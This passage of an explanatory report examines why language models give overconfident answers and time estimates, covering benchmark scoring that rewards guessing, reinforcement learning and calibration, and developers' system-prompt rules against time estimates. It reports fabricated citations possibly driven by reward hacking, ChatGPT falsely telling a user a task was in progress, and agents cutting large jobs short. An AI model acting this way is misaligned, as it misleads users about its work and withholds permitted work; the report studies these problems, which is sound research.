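and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. For s = 20% and δ = 0, it gives about 18% with 100 million statements but only 8% with one million.

The bound allows for "I don't know" as a valid answer. But a model that closely imitates its training text can decline only about as often as the text does, and people rarely write that they don't know a birthday. Pretraining encourages this imitation by pushing δ towards zero, which makes the model calibrated in the sense that its probabilities match the text. This is different from having stated confidence that matches how often the model is right.

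Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text contains no errors, that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, and that the questions resemble the training text. Real text contains errors, which would add to the model's own. They stress that the bound applies only to pretrained models. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would make no errors, but it would no longer imitate the text. The bound also doesn't explain every invention. Models often make up references, even though published papers usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do.

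The bound does not carry over to estimates. Nobody can look up how long three people would need to build a particular website, so there is no single answer for a model to have memorised. Durations also follow patterns, such as bigger jobs usually taking longer, so a model can do much better than chance on a job it has never seen. The analysis also treats all errors alike, so forecasts of 14 minutes and three hours for a 15-minute repair would be equally wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework ignores the size of errors and degrees of uncertainty.

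A weaker version of the argument probably does apply. People who write about a project tend to give a single duration, and a model that imitates them will do the same, whether or not it has a basis for the figure.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Later training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but the usual scoring rewards guessing. Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that even guessing a date at random is better than declining under this scoring, because the guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

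A penalty for errors changes this. Let t be the confidence above which answering should pay, and let each error cost t/(1 − t) points. A guess with a probability q of being right then earns, on average,

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if q is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and the 30% guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version.)

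| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates answers on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with some false details. SWE-bench, a set of software problems, gives the same score to a patch that fails and a reply saying that the model couldn't find the fault.

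Ranking models by accuracy can therefore be misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of them. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, but GPT-5-mini's error rate rose to 76.7%. The change in its totals implies that fewer than one in ten of its additional answers was right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

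### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school exams use them. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question. Otherwise, a benchmark has to apply one hidden confidence threshold throughout, although a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry. They also want this change made in the main benchmarks, because developers and the public give little attention to the existing separate tests for invented answers.

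Kalai and colleagues tested the idea in February 2026 by giving SimpleQA to four models. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple precaution, where the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the average score per question, first under ordinary scoring and then with a stated penalty of 1 point per error.

| Model | Ordinary scoring | Ordinary scoring, with precaution | Stated penalty | Stated penalty, with precaution |
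|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Every model scored worse with the precaution under ordinary scoring, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out, but all of them scored better with it when the stated penalty applied.

Telling the models about the penalty also changed their behavior on its own. When Kalai and colleagues deducted a point per error without telling the models, GPT-5 scored 0.05 and Grok 4 scored 0.02. When told, they scored 0.18 and 0.22. But the models adjusted too little. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by never answering.

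The experiment shows which scoring would reward a known remedy, but not that developers would train better models if the benchmarks changed. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely say how sure they need an answer to be.

### Confidence after later training

In 2023 OpenAI published two charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that the model gave to the answers A, B, C and D closely matched how often those answers were right. Afterwards the match was worse, so the loss of calibration came with later training. The charts are now dated, and they show the model's internal probabilities, not percentages it stated in its replies.

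One suspected cause is that the people and models that rate answers during training prefer confident wording. The evidence is mostly indirect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a reward that favours length and confidence over accuracy will teach a model to write detailed fabrications, and cites research in which models acting as judges favoured longer answers and marked fluent errors as correct. Human raters may have similar preferences. People in the experiments described earlier preferred precise advisers and trusted longer explanations more, but they were not rating answers to train a model.

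According to *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), later training can shift a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on the data and the objective, and praising caution can have the opposite effect to praising confident brevity. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which training on human feedback reduced false answers, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

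Invented citations are a useful comparison because a citation, like a precise figure, makes an answer look better founded than it may be. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve versions of open models 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. Some versions were only pretrained, and others were at various stages of later training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in the pretrained versions and 56.7% in the others. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the models with later training but not in the pretrained ones. Asking only for a longer answer had a weaker effect.

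Naboulsi also trained a small rating model on superficial features of citations, with no information on whether the cited works existed. It scored the answers from models with later training higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A rater who counts sources without opening them would reward extra citations whether or not the works exist.

Naboulsi considers it possible but unproven that such rewards were the cause. Naboulsi had preregistered the prediction that later training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, and this did not happen. Models with later training are also better at following instructions, so they may give sources because they were asked to. Naboulsi says that proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

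### Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards

Developers now train models to reason by having them solve problems with checkable answers. The scoring program typically gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess therefore scores the same as an answer the model was certain of, and sounding sure doesn't lower the score of a wrong answer.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that this training improves reasoning but leaves models far too confident in their wrong answers. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), rewarding correctness does not produce calibration, which has to be trained for, and some researchers do this by adding a confidence term to the reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for the highest average reward can also leave a model with most of its probability on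 a single answer. A user who asks such a model twice will tend to get the same figure.

Training may also affect how models handle tasks it didn't include. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites a study by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call unavailable or unsuitable tools, although the training involved no tools. Ravikumar attributes this to the models having learned to always produce an answer. Ravikumar also cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which reasoning training made models an average of 24% worse at declining unanswerable questions, across two pairs of models.

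Estimates resemble problems whose outcomes depend partly on chance. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to predict the results of genetic experiments as percentages. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given the actual result. This is a proper scoring rule, so the model should have received the highest average reward by reporting its actual probability. But it became badly overconfident when trained with a popular algorithm called GRPO. The average gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies was 29 percentage points, compared with 4 or less for three alternatives. In a simpler simulation, GRPO drove predictions to the extremes of 1% and 99%.

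The cause was a single step in the algorithm. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and then compares the rewards within the group. It subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and a group contains two predictions, 70% and 90%:

- If the event happens, the 90% prediction earns 0.25 more than the 70% prediction.
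- If it doesn't, the 90% prediction earns 1.10 less.
- On average the 90% prediction earns 0.15 less, so training should favour 70%.

In a group of two, however, dividing by the standard deviation makes every gap in reward the same size. The update then depends only on which prediction did better, and the 90% prediction does better 70% of the time, so training favours the exaggerated figure. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, the overconfidence largely disappeared. A model can therefore learn overconfidence even from a well-designed reward, and right-or-wrong scoring isn't the only possible cause.

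The same step helps explain why an early attempt to train on stated penalties failed. Wu and colleagues had varied the penalty from question to question and told the model what it was, but the model's behaviour barely changed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the division erased the size of the penalty. He, He and colleagues removed the division and reduced the largest penalties to keep training stable. When the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A model trained with plain right-or-wrong rewards hardly responded to the target.

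The method worked much less well on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, a larger model's accuracy still fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, almost as much as with right-or-wrong rewards. He et al. observe that errors on such questions often reflect missing knowledge, which leaves less for the model to sort into right and wrong answers.

### Objections and replies

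In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation altogether. They argue that a language model can't choose between answering and declining, because it can only continue a text. In their view, it represents associations between words rather than facts, so it can't detect when it has no basis for an answer. They conclude that the only solution is an outside system that checks claims and blocks unsupported ones.

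A model can also continue a text with "I don't know", though, and GPT-5-mini did so in some form for 63% of the SimpleQA questions. Evidence also suggests that models carry some information about whether they can answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten small open models just before they began to reply, and compared the strongest tendency to start an answer with the strongest tendency to start a refusal. On average, the difference favoured answering more for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small program trained on the activity of the parts involved made better decisions about when to answer than the models did.

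Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that no reward can supply information the model doesn't have. For example, a voice model without a clock can learn to say that it can't time a run, but it can't learn to tell how long the run took.

A second objection is that most benchmarks reward guessing, but this does not prove that they cause models to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms based on benchmark scores. This is plausible, but their survey covers how benchmarks score answers, not how developers use them. Ravikumar distinguishes the reward used during training from the scores that rank finished models, and notes that a benchmark shapes training directly only if developers also train on it. GPT-5-mini is a counterexample to any strong version of the claim that benchmarks cause guessing, because OpenAI released it even though it often declined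 to answer, which lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA. Ravikumar says that training for honesty has reduced the problem in released models, but still considers benchmark reform necessary.

Models can also learn to decline too often. GPT-5-mini got 5.8 percentage points more of the questions right when told to guess. The consistency check lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points. Heavier penalties for wrong answers increase this risk, because a model that never answers always scores zero. At penalties of 3 and 9, a score of zero would have beaten all four models in the test. Nguyen and colleagues also found needless refusals in their small models, which their program reduced by a factor of 2.5. A good scoring scheme therefore has to count the right answers a model withholds as well as the wrong ones it gives.

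### What this means for time estimates

None of the ten benchmarks in the survey tests time estimates. If a coding agent says that a repair will take 15 minutes, SWE-bench checks only the repair. Where training uses the same kind of check, the agent earns the same reward whether it forecasts 15 minutes, forecasts three weeks or gives no forecast. The calculation that makes guessing the higher-scoring choice on factual questions therefore doesn't apply directly, but such a check wouldn't correct a bad forecast either.

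Later training could then affect time estimates only indirectly. A model that has learned always to produce an answer in mathematics may do the same when someone asks how long a job will take, much as the models in Yin and colleagues' study carried a habit over to tasks involving tools. Raters may also prefer "two to three weeks" to "I can't tell", especially since they can't check either. Both are inferences from studies that did not measure time estimates.

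Differences between current models suggest that the habit of giving specific figures is not inevitable. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's test without time cues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often gave no figure at first, while GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, always gave one. Something in the models' development probably explains the difference, but the experiment can't show what.

Grading forecasts as right or wrong would also reward an agent for giving a specific figure when it has little idea how long a task will take. The ten repairs in the first section, for example, lasted between 2 and 150 minutes. If the agent can't tell them apart in advance and gets 1 point for each forecast within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time, its best policy is to say "6 minutes" every time. That forecast is right for the repairs of 4, 5, 7 and 9 minutes, so it scores 0.4 points on average, although half the repairs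 take 14 minutes or more. An agent that said it couldn't narrow the time down would score nothing.

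## Why do some developers tell models to give no time estimates?

For at least part of the period between December 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic instructed its coding agent, Claude Code, not to estimate how long work would take. The instruction included no reason, but the likely reasons are that the estimates had little basis and that users could mistake them for promises. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a narrower rule against saying when it would deliver work that it could not do in the background.

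Both rules belong to a system prompt, the instructions that a developer's software places before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat apps, and is the only major AI lab to do so according to Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). It does not publish Claude Code's system prompt, so the wording of both rules comes from copies that users extracted.

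### How the rule in Claude Code changed

| Date of the copy | Rule | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | "Never suggest timelines" | Planning |
| Undated | "Never give time estimates or predictions" | All tasks, including the agent's own work |
| Between February and April 2026 | "Avoid giving time estimates or predictions" | The agent's own work and users' projects |
| 22 June 2026 | No such rule listed | |

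It is unclear when the rule against time estimates first appeared. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compares the prompts before and after a September 2025 update, and the rule is not among the changes it shows. The December copy, in *Claude Code System Prompt*, has a section headed "Planning without timelines". It required the agent to break work into concrete steps, leave scheduling to the user, and avoid phrases like "this will take 2-3 weeks" or "we can do this later".

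The undated wording appears in *Claude Code* and in *Claude Desktop*, a copy of the desktop app's prompt. The desktop copy forbids the same two phrases as the December version, plus others such as "this is a quick fix". Its scope is wider, like the later version's, so it probably dates from between the two versions.

The softer version, in *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, lists Claude 4.5 and 4.6 as the newest model family. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on 16 April, so this version probably dates from between those releases. Anthropic had already softened many absolute commands in the September update, so the change from "never" to "avoid" may not mean that it had reconsidered time estimates in particular.

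By late June the rule was apparently gone. *Claude Code System Prompts*, a list by the software maker Piebald, contains more than 500 pieces of prompt text that a script extracts directly from Claude Code's program files. Seven of them cover how to do tasks, the part of the prompt where the rule appeared earlier in the year, and none of the seven is about time estimates. But the list gives only a title and a short description of each piece, so the rule could still be a line inside a longer one. Anthropic also changes the prompt often, so the rule may have returned since June.

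A month later, Anthropic announced in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said that strict rules had prevented older models' worst mistakes but were wrong for some requests, and that newer models could use their own judgement. The post does not mention time estimates. It reports no measurable loss on Anthropic's coding evaluations, but tests of whether code works would not detect worse time estimates.

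### ChatGPT's rule against promising later work

According to the extracted prompt in *GPT-5*, dated 23 August 2025, ChatGPT cannot work in the background and deliver a result later. The prompt therefore prohibits it from estimating how long its future work will take and from asking users to wait.

TechRadar's *I can't actually keep working on a long manual task like this* describes a case the rule was meant to prevent. ChatGPT told a user that the first stage of a long transcription was in progress, but later said it could not keep working after its reply ended. The user eventually had it transcribe one page at a time. In *ChatGPT can’t give me a timeframe properly*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone explains to a frustrated user that messages such as "30–45 seconds left" are guesses.

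When ChatGPT is not working on a task, any remaining time it states is false. Claude Code does carry out its tasks, so its forecasts can be right or wrong, and a ban on them needs a different justification. OpenAI's reason also does not apply to any product that works in the background.

### What the published guidelines ask for

A model can also give an estimate and say how uncertain it is. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes the general guideline "Express uncertainty", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This guideline is a default at the lowest level of authority, and users and developers can override such defaults under the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models could therefore ask for a single confident figure, or for no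 estimate at all.

Anthropic's published chat prompts deal with uncertainty topic by topic. In the April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic instructs the model to tell users when it can't know about events after its training data ends. For legal and financial questions, Anthropic instructs it to avoid confident recommendations and give people the facts they need to decide for themselves. The old Claude Code rule also left the decision to the user, but gave them no facts about duration.

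The December prompt for Claude Code also contained a more general instruction, just above the ban on timelines, to investigate when something was uncertain before confirming what the user believed. For time estimates, that would mean looking for records of similar jobs before answering, which is more useful than giving no estimate if such records exist.

### Instructions and training are different

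A system prompt affects a model's behavior only in the product that uses the prompt. Developers who use the same model through Anthropic's API get none of Claude Code's rules, and Claude Code users can edit those rules on their own computers with a program from Piebald. Training changes the model itself, so its effects carry over to every product that uses the model.

A rule may disappear from the prompt because training has made it unnecessary. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* offers this explanation for other rules that Anthropic dropped in September 2025, but it is a guess. Anthropic may equally have decided that the estimates did little harm, or removed the rule while shortening the prompt.

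None of these documents describes a training penalty for time estimates. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* does describe the Spec as a target that the company can train towards and evaluate against, not as a claim that its models already behave that way. But a general default about uncertainty is very different from a penalty for writing "two weeks".

Current models have not learned to refuse such questions altogether. Fable 5.1 gave forecasts in Claude Code when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for them. It may still have learned not to volunteer timelines, which the December rule was about. One could test this by sending the same planning requests to older and newer Claude models through the API, without a system prompt, and counting how many plans contain durations.

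### The case for leaving estimates out

The main argument for the rule is that models have too little basis for their time estimates. When agents forecast their own runtime, they are typically wrong by a factor of about three, and an estimate in a project plan may not even refer to the agent's work.

People also treat time estimates as commitments. If an employee says a feature will take a week, colleagues arrange their work around that estimate, and the employee will usually warn them if the feature is running late. An agent may have no later session in which to warn the user, who may have already copied the estimate into a project schedule, where nobody can see that it came from a model.

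A ban is also easy to follow. An instruction to give only well-founded estimates requires the model to judge how good its grounds are, and the rule exists because models do this poorly. With a ban, the developer can check compliance by searching the agent's replies for durations.

A ban on time estimates removes useful estimates along with useless ones. Current agents tend to forecast longer times for longer jobs, so a user could infer that a job estimated at "2 hours" will probably take longer than one estimated at "5 minutes", even if both figures are wrong. The ban made more sense for an agent like Opus 4.8, whose guesses on ProgramBench hardly varied.

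### The case against

Users still have to plan. Someone who starts an agent before a meeting wants to know whether it will be done afterwards, and a team choosing between two repairs wants to know which will take longer. If the agent gives no estimate, they have to guess. An experienced programmer may guess better than the agent, but someone who has never seen the code has less information than an agent that has just read it.

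A ban on stating estimates also doesn't stop an agent from acting on them. The blogger whose Claude Code finished a "3-4 weeks" plan in eleven minutes argues that agents cut work short because they measure it in weeks of human work. In this account, an agent decides whether to continue by comparing the remaining effort with the time it thinks it has, so if it overestimates the effort by a factor of 40, nearly every large job looks too big.

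The blogger describes several ways in which this shows:

- The agent finishes one phase in four minutes, announces that the next is a substantial effort of one to two weeks, and asks whether to go on.
- It declares a thorough reorganisation of the code out of scope and makes a small local repair instead.
- It divides a single change into phases that suit a human working week.

The estimates do harm on large jobs, where an agent could save people the most time, because the agent estimates small jobs in hours, which seems acceptable. Each unnecessary question also interrupts the user, who may see "one to two weeks" and agree to only part of the work.

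The evidence for this argument is anecdotal. The factor of 40 comes from another developer's report that Claude estimated six to eight hours for a phase and finished it in about ten minutes. Neither developer reports testing whether the estimate caused an agent to stop. Agents also pause for other reasons. For example, the early 2026 prompt for Claude Code required confirmation before risky or irreversible actions. Phases let a person check one change before the next builds on it, so the blogger goes too far in claiming that they serve no purpose for machines.

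The measured forecasts only partly support the argument. Models' errors in forecasting their own runtime are much smaller than 40-fold, so an agent that relied on those forecasts would seldom misjudge a large job that badly. However, models give longer durations for a human than for themselves, and an agent not asked for a forecast might plan with the human figure. How much time an agent thinks it has can also affect its effort, as Opus 5.5's aircraft designs showed, but that test used a limit set by the researchers, not the agent's own estimate.

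Anthropic may have seen a similar problem. The early 2026 prompt that discouraged time estimates also described the agent as able to complete tasks that would otherwise "take too long", and told it to let the user judge whether a task was too large to attempt. Piebald's June list still includes this instruction, so Anthropic seems to have dropped the rule against time estimates but kept one that discourages agents from turning down work because of its size.

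An experiment could test the blogger's claim by giving an agent the same large jobs with and without a record of how quickly it had finished earlier ones. If inflated estimates make the agent stop to ask, it should complete more of the jobs without stopping when it has the record.

### What an agent could offer instead

The blogger suggests describing the size of a job in files or tool calls, because human durations in the training text are then less likely to influence the answer. A file count can be grounded. If an agent searches a program and finds that 14 files use an outdated function, the user can repeat the search. The number of tool calls is usually another forecast, because the agent doesn't know how many repairs will fail before one works. The user can't work out from either figure when the job will be finished, but can see from the file count how much there will be to review.

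If the user needs a duration, the agent can give a range and state its basis, such as "10 to 25 minutes, based on eight earlier repairs to this part of the program". This requires a record of those repairs, which the harness can keep automatically by saving each job's type and duration to a file. It can then give the agent the latest entries before the next job. The harness can also add the elapsed time to every message, which helps the agent notice during the work if its estimate was wrong.

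Writing a fixed speed into the prompt is easier but less reliable. The blogger proposes telling the agent that it produces about 100 lines of code a minute and does a human's week of work in about ten minutes. Unless the user has measured these rates, they are ungrounded numbers too. They also go out of date with each new model or switch to a faster service, whereas a log that drops its oldest entries adjusts after a few jobs.

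An agent with no record of how long similar work took can say that it has no basis for an estimate, but it should look for a record first. Anthropic's chat prompt for Opus 4.7 requires the model to search for a suitable tool before telling a user that it lacks access to something, and a coding agent could check for logs in the same way. If it finds none, it could reply: "I have no record of similar repairs, so I can't say how long this will take. I'll report back after the first test run." This tells the user when to expect more information, though not when the work will end.

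## How is calibration measured, and how do current models score?

Measuring calibration requires knowing how sure the model was of each claim and whether the claim was right. The best models of 2026 are well calibrated on questions with a short, checkable answer, though a few are underconfident. The ranges they give for quantities are still too narrow, and agents overestimate their chances of finishing difficult jobs. Good calibration on one task is only weak evidence of good calibration on another. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated at spotting AI-generated portraits, but its Ultra version gave itself an average 62% chance of solving each problem in a mathematical set and solved 10% of them.

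### Asking, reading probabilities and counting agreement

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works with any model, and researchers score the same figure that users see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, caution that the wording of the request affects the result. A stated percentage also depends on both whether the model has any information about its own uncertainty and whether it expresses that information accurately.

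Researchers can also read the probability that the model computes for each token. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the model's probability for the whole answer is their product, 0.68. Longer answers get smaller products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.88. Both figures measure how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the claim is to be true. For example, "about 15 minutes" and "roughly a quarter of an hour" are the same forecast, but the model splits its probability between them. Many commercial services also don't disclose these probabilities.

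Counting agreement means asking a model the same question in several separate sessions and taking the share of matching answers as its confidence. If seven of ten answers match, the confidence is 70%. For numbers, someone has to decide how close two answers must be to match. Asking ten times also takes ten times as much compute as asking once. The method fails when a model repeats the same mistake, so an agent that forecasts 15 minutes for every job would get a confidence of 100%.

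Repeating a task can still expose an unstable answer. In one task from *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), agents had to estimate from noisy data how strongly one variable affected another. The true value was 0.42. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three runs because it chose its method anew each time. A user who saw only one run could not have known how much the estimate depended on that choice.

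### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram groups claims by stated confidence and plots the share of each group that proved right against the group's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's stated confidence with its results. In August 2026, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each, then worked on them for about three weeks with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers removed 13 entries that someone had already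 solved or that did not pose a proper question. The model solved nine of the remaining 87.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Every point would lie far below the diagonal. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses such a diagram into one number, the average gap between the last two columns, with each row weighted by its number of problems:

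ECE = (42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 = 0.513

The stated chances were therefore about 51 percentage points too high, probably in part because of how the model chose the problems. If its estimates for a large number of conjectures contain random errors, the ones it rates above 50% will include many that it happened to overrate. Khaitan and colleagues have no data on conjectures it rated lower, so the gap might be smaller for problems somebody else picked.

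ECE has two well-known weaknesses. It changes with the choice of bands, which researchers rarely justify. A model can also bring it close to zero without distinguishing between claims, by giving its average success rate as its confidence in every one.

### The Brier score and resolution

The Brier score, which doesn't use bands, is the average squared difference between each claim's stated probability and its outcome (1 if the claim was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. A claim made at 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

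Exaggerating doesn't pay. If a claim has a true probability q and the speaker states p, the expected cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on what the speaker states, and the first is smallest when p = q. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

Suppose 60% of a set of claims are true, and three speakers each give a confidence for every claim. One always says 60%. A careful speaker sorts the claims into two equal groups and says 90% for one and 30% for the other, which are the actual shares of true claims in each group. An overconfident speaker sorts them the same way but says 100% and 60%.

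| Speaker | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Careful: 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Overconfident: 100% and 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

The Brier score distinguishes the careful speaker from the one who always says 60%, which ECE does not. The overconfident speaker has the worst ECE but a better Brier score than the one who always says 60%, because in this example separating likely claims from unlikely ones improves the score more than inexact percentages worsen it.

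AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well stated confidence separates true claims from false ones. It is the chance that a random true claim received a higher confidence than a random false one, with ties counting half. Steyvers and colleagues used it to compare readers with models. Adding ten points to every stated percentage leaves AUROC unchanged, so a high value doesn't show whether claims given 90% confidence are true 90% of the time.

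The Brier score combines both properties, and one can take it apart again. Let group k contain the n_k claims, out of N in total, that share a stated probability p_k. Let o_k be the share of that group that is true, and ō the share of all claims that are true. Then

Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum is the calibration error, this time with squared gaps. The second is the resolution, which improves the score when a speaker finds groups with different success rates. The last term depends only on how many claims are true. For the careful speaker, the calibration error is 0, the resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, and the last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15.

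GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's Brier score on the conjectures was 0.351. Stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and stating 10% every time about 0.09. The five bands imply a calibration error of 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty term of 0.093, so nearly all of the avoidable loss came from percentages that were too high.

The model tended somewhat to give higher ratings to the problems it went on to solve, with an AUROC of 0.714, where random ranking would score 0.5. Khaitan and colleagues note that it solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, against 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited computing time would do better to start with the high-rated ones. But with only nine solved problems, the margin of error on the AUROC is about 0.2 in either direction by a standard approximation, so the low end of the range is close to random ranking.

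### Which source of confidence works best?

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) uses these measures to compare ways of obtaining a confidence estimate across four models. Each cell gives the AUROC (higher is better), followed by the ECE (lower is better).

| Model | Asking for a percentage | Agreement among ten answers | Probability of the word "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785 / 0.117 | 0.810 / 0.075 | 0.697 / 0.201 |
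| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809 / 0.076 | 0.734 / 0.086 | – |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814 / 0.087 | 0.786 / 0.092 | 0.705 / 0.124 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 / 0.025 | 0.749 / 0.090 | – |

For the last column, the researchers ask the model whether its own answer is true and read the probability it gives the token "True". Sampling ten answers separated right answers from wrong ones better only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest of the Google models here. For the other three, asking the model worked better and took a tenth of the compute.

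In the same comparison, histogram binning made Gemini 3.5 Flash resemble the speaker who always says 60%. The method replaces each stated percentage with the model's success rate on questions with known answers where it stated a percentage in the same band. It cut the ECE from 0.076 to 0.004, close to a perfect 0, but also cut the AUROC from 0.809 to 0.575. Platt scaling, a gentler adjustment, lowered the ECE only to 0.040 but kept the AUROC at 0.807. Choosing between the methods by ECE alone would favor histogram binning, even though it discarded most of the information that separates right answers from wrong ones.

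### Ranges for quantities

A time estimate is better given as a range with a probability, such as "90% sure that this will take 5 to 20 minutes", than as a single figure with a percentage, because it is seldom simply right or wrong. Coverage is the share of such ranges that contain the true value, and for 90% ranges it should be 90%. Coverage isn't enough on its own, because a model can raise it by giving absurdly wide ranges, such as "between one second and ten years".

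The Winkler interval score therefore charges for width as well. For a range from L to U at a confidence level of 1 − α,

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the nearest end, if it lies outside)

and lower is better. At the 90% level α is 0.1, so each minute outside the range costs 20 points. Suppose a job takes 4 minutes. The range 5 to 20 is 15 minutes wide and misses by one minute, so it scores 15 + 20 = 35. The range 2 to 30 contains the true value and scores only its width, 28. The wider range wins, despite being almost twice as wide.

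Because of the factor of 20, a speaker gets the lowest expected score by giving the range they believe has a 5% chance of a miss on each side. Moving the lower end down by one minute always adds one point, and it removes 20 whenever the job turns out to be shorter than the new lower end. The move therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance of such a short job is more than one in 20. The same holds for moving the upper end up.

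### Why errors in time are best scored as ratios

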